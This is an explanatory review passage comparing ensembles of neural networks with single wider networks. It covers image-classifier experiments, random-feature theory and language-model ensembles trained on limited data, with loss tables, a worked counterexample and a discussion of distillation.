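### One wide network against four narrow ones

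Abe and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a network of the same depth whose layers are four times as wide. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by the same procedure, on which most networks do worse.

Two models with the same average score can do well on different images. To check whether this was true of the ensemble and the wide network, Abe and colleagues calculated how much each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18 for each test image. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about what one would expect from two ensembles of equal performance. Comparing an ensemble of VGG-11 networks with the same wide network gave much the same result.

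Since the Brier gain equals the variance of the members' predictions, the images on which small networks disagree are largely the ones that a wider network predicts better. Abe and colleagues conclude that this disagreement is an estimate of how much added capacity would improve predictions.

The comparison matched the two models on performance, though, not on number of parameters. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so a network four times as wide has about 16 times the weights. To equal the ensemble, which has about 45 million parameters, the wide network needed about 180 million, roughly four times as many.

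### Shifted data and uncertainty

An ensemble usually has a lower loss than its members on corrupted images. Abe and colleagues asked whether it also does better than a single network that is equally good on ordinary images. They compared error on ordinary and shifted images for 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. When the two errors were plotted against each other, the single networks fell close to a straight line, so a network's error on ordinary images predicted its error on shifted ones. Taori and colleagues had earlier proposed calling a model "effectively robust" only if it does better on shifted data than this line predicts.

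The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks, and separate fits to the two groups had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles also showed no extra robustness in log loss, Brier score or a measure of calibration, and ensembles that mixed architectures did no better. The gains under shift in the earlier experiments are real, but a single network with the same loss as the ensemble on unshifted data should have them too.

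Abe and colleagues also questioned the common view that disagreement among members means an input is unfamiliar. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 − Σ p_k², which is 0 when all the probability is on one class. The ensemble's uncertainty is the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their predictions. If member A predicts (0.9, 0.1) and member B predicts (0.5, 0.5), their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. Adding the variance of 0.08 gives 0.42, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction (0.7, 0.3).

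Members disagreed more on shifted images because the individual networks were less certain, which a user could have seen from one network. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance of their predictions was nearly the same for ordinary and shifted data. The El Niño forecasts described earlier are an exception, because at long ranges only the disagreement gave any warning.

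### An infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model

There is a theoretical argument for why width and averaging should have the same effect. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature regression, a simplified neural network in which the hidden layer stays as it was at random initialisation and training changes only the last layer. With D random features φ_i, the model predicts

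$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

and training fits the weights θ_i. The model is overparameterised if it has more features than training examples. Many choices of weights then fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Their theorem states that the average of infinitely many such models, each with its own random features, makes exactly the same predictions as one model with infinitely many features.

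The idea of the proof is visible with a single training example. Let its target be y, let a_i be the value of feature i on that example, and let b_i be its value on a new input. The smallest weights that fit the example give the prediction

$$f = y\,\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

As the number of features grows, the two sums approach their expected values, so the infinitely wide model predicts cy, where c = E[ab]/E[a²]. Now split each b_i into c·a_i and a remainder u_i, which is uncorrelated with a_i. The finite model's prediction becomes

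$$f = cy + y\,\frac{\sum_i a_i u_i}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

The second term is the finite model's deviation from the infinitely wide one. If it averages to zero over random draws of the features, an infinite ensemble also predicts cy. With more training examples, the sums become matrices and the argument has the same form.

The second term averages to zero if u_i has a mean of zero for every value of a_i, as it does for the Gaussian features that earlier proofs assumed. Dern and colleagues claim the result under much weaker conditions, which mainly exclude extreme feature values and training examples whose features are linearly dependent. Under those conditions the equality is not exact, because a_i also appears in the denominator, so a lack of correlation between a_i and u_i does not guarantee that the term averages to zero.

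Two features are enough for a counterexample. Suppose a² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and b = a³. Then E[a²] = 1 and E[ab] = 1.25, so the infinitely wide model predicts 1.25y. A model with two features predicts 0.5y if both have the low value, 1.5y if both have the high value, and 1.25y if they differ. An infinite ensemble of these two-feature models therefore predicts 1.125y.

The discrepancy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/D, and with 200 features the ensemble predicts about 1.249y. The theorem is therefore a very good approximation when each member has many more features than the dataset has examples. Dern and colleagues noticed that the two predictions did not consistently agree when ReLU models had barely more features than examples. They attributed this to numerical instability, but some of the difference may be real.

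Real ensembles are finite, so they also compared M models of D features each with one model of MD features. For Gaussian features, their formula makes a model's variance proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), where N is the number of training examples. With N = 12, as in some of their experiments, an ensemble of four 200-feature models has only about 5% more variance than one 800-feature model, but an ensemble of four 20-feature models has 2.4 times the variance of one 80-feature model. The single model is always at least as good in this setting, and the two are nearly equal only if each ensemble member is already very wide.

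The theory also explains disagreement among members in a way that fits the image results. If the members' average prediction equals that of the infinitely wide model, the variance among members is their expected squared distance from that model's prediction. The variance then measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity, which need not match any standard notion of uncertainty about the data.

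Dern and colleagues tested real networks on California house prices, using 12,000 training examples and ensemble members with three layers of 256 units. Ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters had nearly identical errors. The evidence is limited to one small regression task, and the theory leaves out feature learning, an important part of deep learning.

### Language models with 200 million tokens

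Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they studied how to train the best language model on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text and networks of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, far larger than usual for so little data.

With ordinary settings, the loss of a single network eventually rose with more passes through the data or more parameters, and the best loss was 3.75 nats per token. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training, prevented this rise. The best value for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily with the number of parameters, so Kim and colleagues could fit a curve and estimate its limit. They did the same for ensembles with averaged logits.

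| What grows without limit | Estimated limit of the log loss |
|---|---|
| Size of one network | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter members | 3.34 |
| Number of the same members, with settings retuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Number and size of members | 3.17 |

The difference between 3.43 and 3.27 means about 17% more probability on the correct token. These limits are extrapolations, but the one for single networks is a short extrapolation, because the fitted curve puts the 1.4-billion-parameter network within 0.04 of it. Repeating the fit with three random seeds moved the estimates by at most 0.02. Three members of 300 million parameters already had a loss below 3.43, so the ensemble's advantage does not depend on extrapolating its loss. The 3.17 figure is less certain because it requires extrapolating first over the number of members and then over their size.

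Ensemble members can be too small. The limit for 150-million-parameter members was worse than the limit for a single network, so no number of them would have matched it.

The gain also appeared when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. One network trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single network trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, but it used the original hyperparameters, which had done worse than Kim and colleagues' own on the smaller dataset.

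### Why the best members are overfitted

Large ensembles did better when each member was trained with more passes through the data and less weight decay than was best for a single network. This left each member more overfitted.

Weight decay stops a network from fitting its training data too closely, which reduces the variance between runs but adds bias. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a single network, which has the full variance. Averaging logits lowers the variance without changing the bias, so there is less reason to accept added bias as the ensemble grows.

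Kim and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly how many members an ensemble needs before the retuned settings give a lower loss. A single network with its own best settings had a loss of 3.57, and the limit for an ensemble of such networks was 3.34. By the 1/M law, the loss with M members should be about 3.34 + 0.23/M. For the retuned settings, the limit was 3.27. The reported losses, about 3.37 with four members and 3.32 with eight, fit 3.27 + 0.40/M.

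| Members | Settings best for one network | Settings best for a large ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 3.40 |
| 8 | 3.37 | 3.32 |
| Unlimited | 3.34 | 3.27 |

On this estimate, a member with the retuned settings is 0.10 nats worse than the best single network, but an ensemble of three or more such members is better than that network. Useful overfitting still has a limit, because averaging cannot remove errors that all the members learn from the same text.

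Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, worked out how this changes the best time to stop training. They analysed ensembles of random-feature models that pass repeatedly over the same data. In one case, the expected squared error late in training is approximately

$$c + \frac{d}{\tau} + \frac{h\sqrt{\tau}}{M}$$

Here τ is the training time and c, d and h are positive constants. The first two terms are the error that all members share, which falls towards c as training continues. The last term is the variance between members, which grows with training time but shrinks as the number of members M increases. The error is lowest when τ^(3/2) = 2dM/h, so the best training time grows as M^(2/3), and eight members should each train four times as long as a single network. Depending on how the target is spread over the features, the best time can also grow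 in proportion to M or stay bounded.

This calculation assumes noise-free targets and exactly as many parameters as training examples, so its exponents should not carry over to language models. Yang and colleagues did find the same pattern in language models, though. They trained 20 networks for 40 passes over 20 million tokens and measured the part of the loss that averaging could remove. At every stage of training, this part fell roughly as 1/M with the number of members M, and it grew about tenfold during training. In a separate experiment with up to four members, the best number of passes grew only as M^0.27, so four members should train about 45% longer than one.

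### Repeated passes over 100 million tokens

Yang and colleagues also compared ensembles with larger networks at equal training compute, using 100 million tokens. Doubling a network's width quadruples its parameters, so they compared four networks of 85 million parameters with one of 340 million that was twice as wide. The ensemble's loss was 0.16 nats lower. Across six member sizes, ensembles of four beat the corresponding wider or deeper network by 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

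None of these networks used weight decay, which probably exaggerates the ensemble's advantage, because large single networks overfit early without it. Kim and colleagues' stronger weight decay had lowered the limit for a single network by about 0.3 nats. A rough comparison from their figures gives 3.37 for four tuned members and 3.47 for one tuned network with as many parameters, an advantage of 0.10. That comparison does not hold compute equal either. The ensemble uses about four times the training compute, because its retuned members make about 32 passes through the data and the large network makes 8.

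*Scaling Theory for SlowRunning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analyses the same kind of random-feature model. It too reports language-model experiments in which, at fixed compute, adding members can be better than adding width when further training or width no longer gives steady improvement.

The NanoGPT Slowrun is a contest for the lowest loss on 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026) describes the organisers' best result, in which an ensemble of ten networks with 1.8 billion parameters each matched what a standard network would normally need a billion tokens to reach. According to a Korean summary of the post, also titled *NanoGPT Slowrun*, after 12 passes through the data the single network's loss rose from 3.295 to 3.310 while the ensemble's fell from 3.185 to 3.166, widening the gap from 0.110 to 0.144. The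 summary miscounts the members as 18, so its exact figures deserve some caution, but the pattern matches the prediction of the bias and variance argument.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) then tried to build a better ensemble with the same number of passes. Their baseline averaged the probabilities of eight independent networks trained for 32 passes each, 256 in total, and reached a loss of 3.048. Sixteen networks trained for 16 passes each did worse. For the new method, they trained only two networks, for 128 passes each. They raised and lowered the learning rate in two-pass cycles and saved a snapshot at the end of each cycle, giving 128 snapshots in total. They also trained most snapshots to imitate the previous one, and used a small held-out set to choose each snapshot's weight in the final average.

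This reached a loss of 3.003 with the same 256 passes, and 2.987 with 960. It matched the baseline after about 56 passes. Without the imitation step the loss was 3.028, so that step accounted for more than half of the improvement over the baseline. Independent training is therefore not always the way to get useful members in the fewest passes. The result is weaker evidence about diversity, because imitation made successive snapshots more alike and the ensemble still improved.

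### When the larger network wins

How much the networks can still gain from more training on the data explains a large part of the conflict. Mandal and colleagues also tested very small budgets, where every network was still far from overfitting.

| How the passes were spent | Log loss |
|---|---|
| One network, one pass | 3.802 |
| Four networks, one pass each | 3.687 |
| Two networks, two passes each | 3.501 |
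| One network, four passes | 3.365 |

Averaging four networks improved log loss by 0.115 nats over one network, but giving one network three more passes improved it by 0.437. At this early stage of training, a second network only relearns what the first has already learned. The advantage of a single network is even greater with fresh text, because the network learns something from each new token that it would not learn from repetition. In Yang and colleagues' theory, the usual rules for one-pass training hold until the recommended network is about as large as the dataset. Ensembles become worth considering only beyond that point.

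Scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, because image classifiers also train on the same photographs many times, and member size matters for them too. In Webb and colleagues' experiments with separately trained members, four large DenseNets beat 16 small ones that used about the same memory. Together with the failure of the 150-million-parameter language models, this suggests enlarging a network while the added size still brings a good improvement, and only then training more networks.

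The theory of Dern and colleagues, in which increasing width provides every benefit of averaging, holds the features fixed. An infinitely wide random-feature model has every possible feature from the start. A real network must learn its features, and even a larger one may learn only some of the useful ones, as the multi-view theory supposes. That would explain how the limit for an ensemble could be lower than for a single network of any size, though Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

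Ensembles can beat a single larger model even with random-feature models, if the models are small. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, each ensemble member had half as many parameters as there were examples, and the single model could grow only until it had as many parameters as examples. Ensembling won at large budgets. Variance is highest when the two numbers are equal, so widening the single model moved it toward that peak. Dern and colleagues' models already had many more parameters than examples.

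### Which cost to count

The better choice can depend on whether the priority is to save parameters, training compute or prediction compute. The four ResNet-18s had about a quarter of the parameters of the wide network that matched them. Kim and colleagues' ensembles beat a single network with the same number of parameters but used more training compute. Ensemble members can train on separate machines that never communicate, whereas a network too large for one machine needs fast connections between several. Abe and colleagues consider ensembling a reliable way to improve an existing network and note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

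The ensemble's main disadvantage is that every prediction requires a pass through every member. Mandal and colleagues accept that this rules out ensembles in many applications. A popular model may use far more compute on predictions over its lifetime than on training, in which case a network that needs eight times as much compute per prediction has to be much better to be worth using.

Distilling the ensemble into a single network avoids most of the extra computation at prediction time. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight networks, each with 300 million parameters, as the teacher. They generated new text from it and trained a new network of the same size as each member on a mixture of that text and the original tokens. This student had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary network of its size and 3.32 for the teacher. By their calculation, it kept 83% of the ensemble's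 gain with an eighth of the computation per prediction. Its loss was also below 3.43, the estimated limit for single networks of any size trained in the ordinary way.

That result shows that a single small network can represent a much better predictor than ordinary training on 200 million tokens finds, so the ensemble's advantage comes at least partly from how it uses the data rather than from its size. Training the student does add to the total training compute. Kim and colleagues also distilled a single 300-million-parameter network into a new one of the same size. The student matched the limit of 3.43, so some of the gain is possible without training an ensemble.
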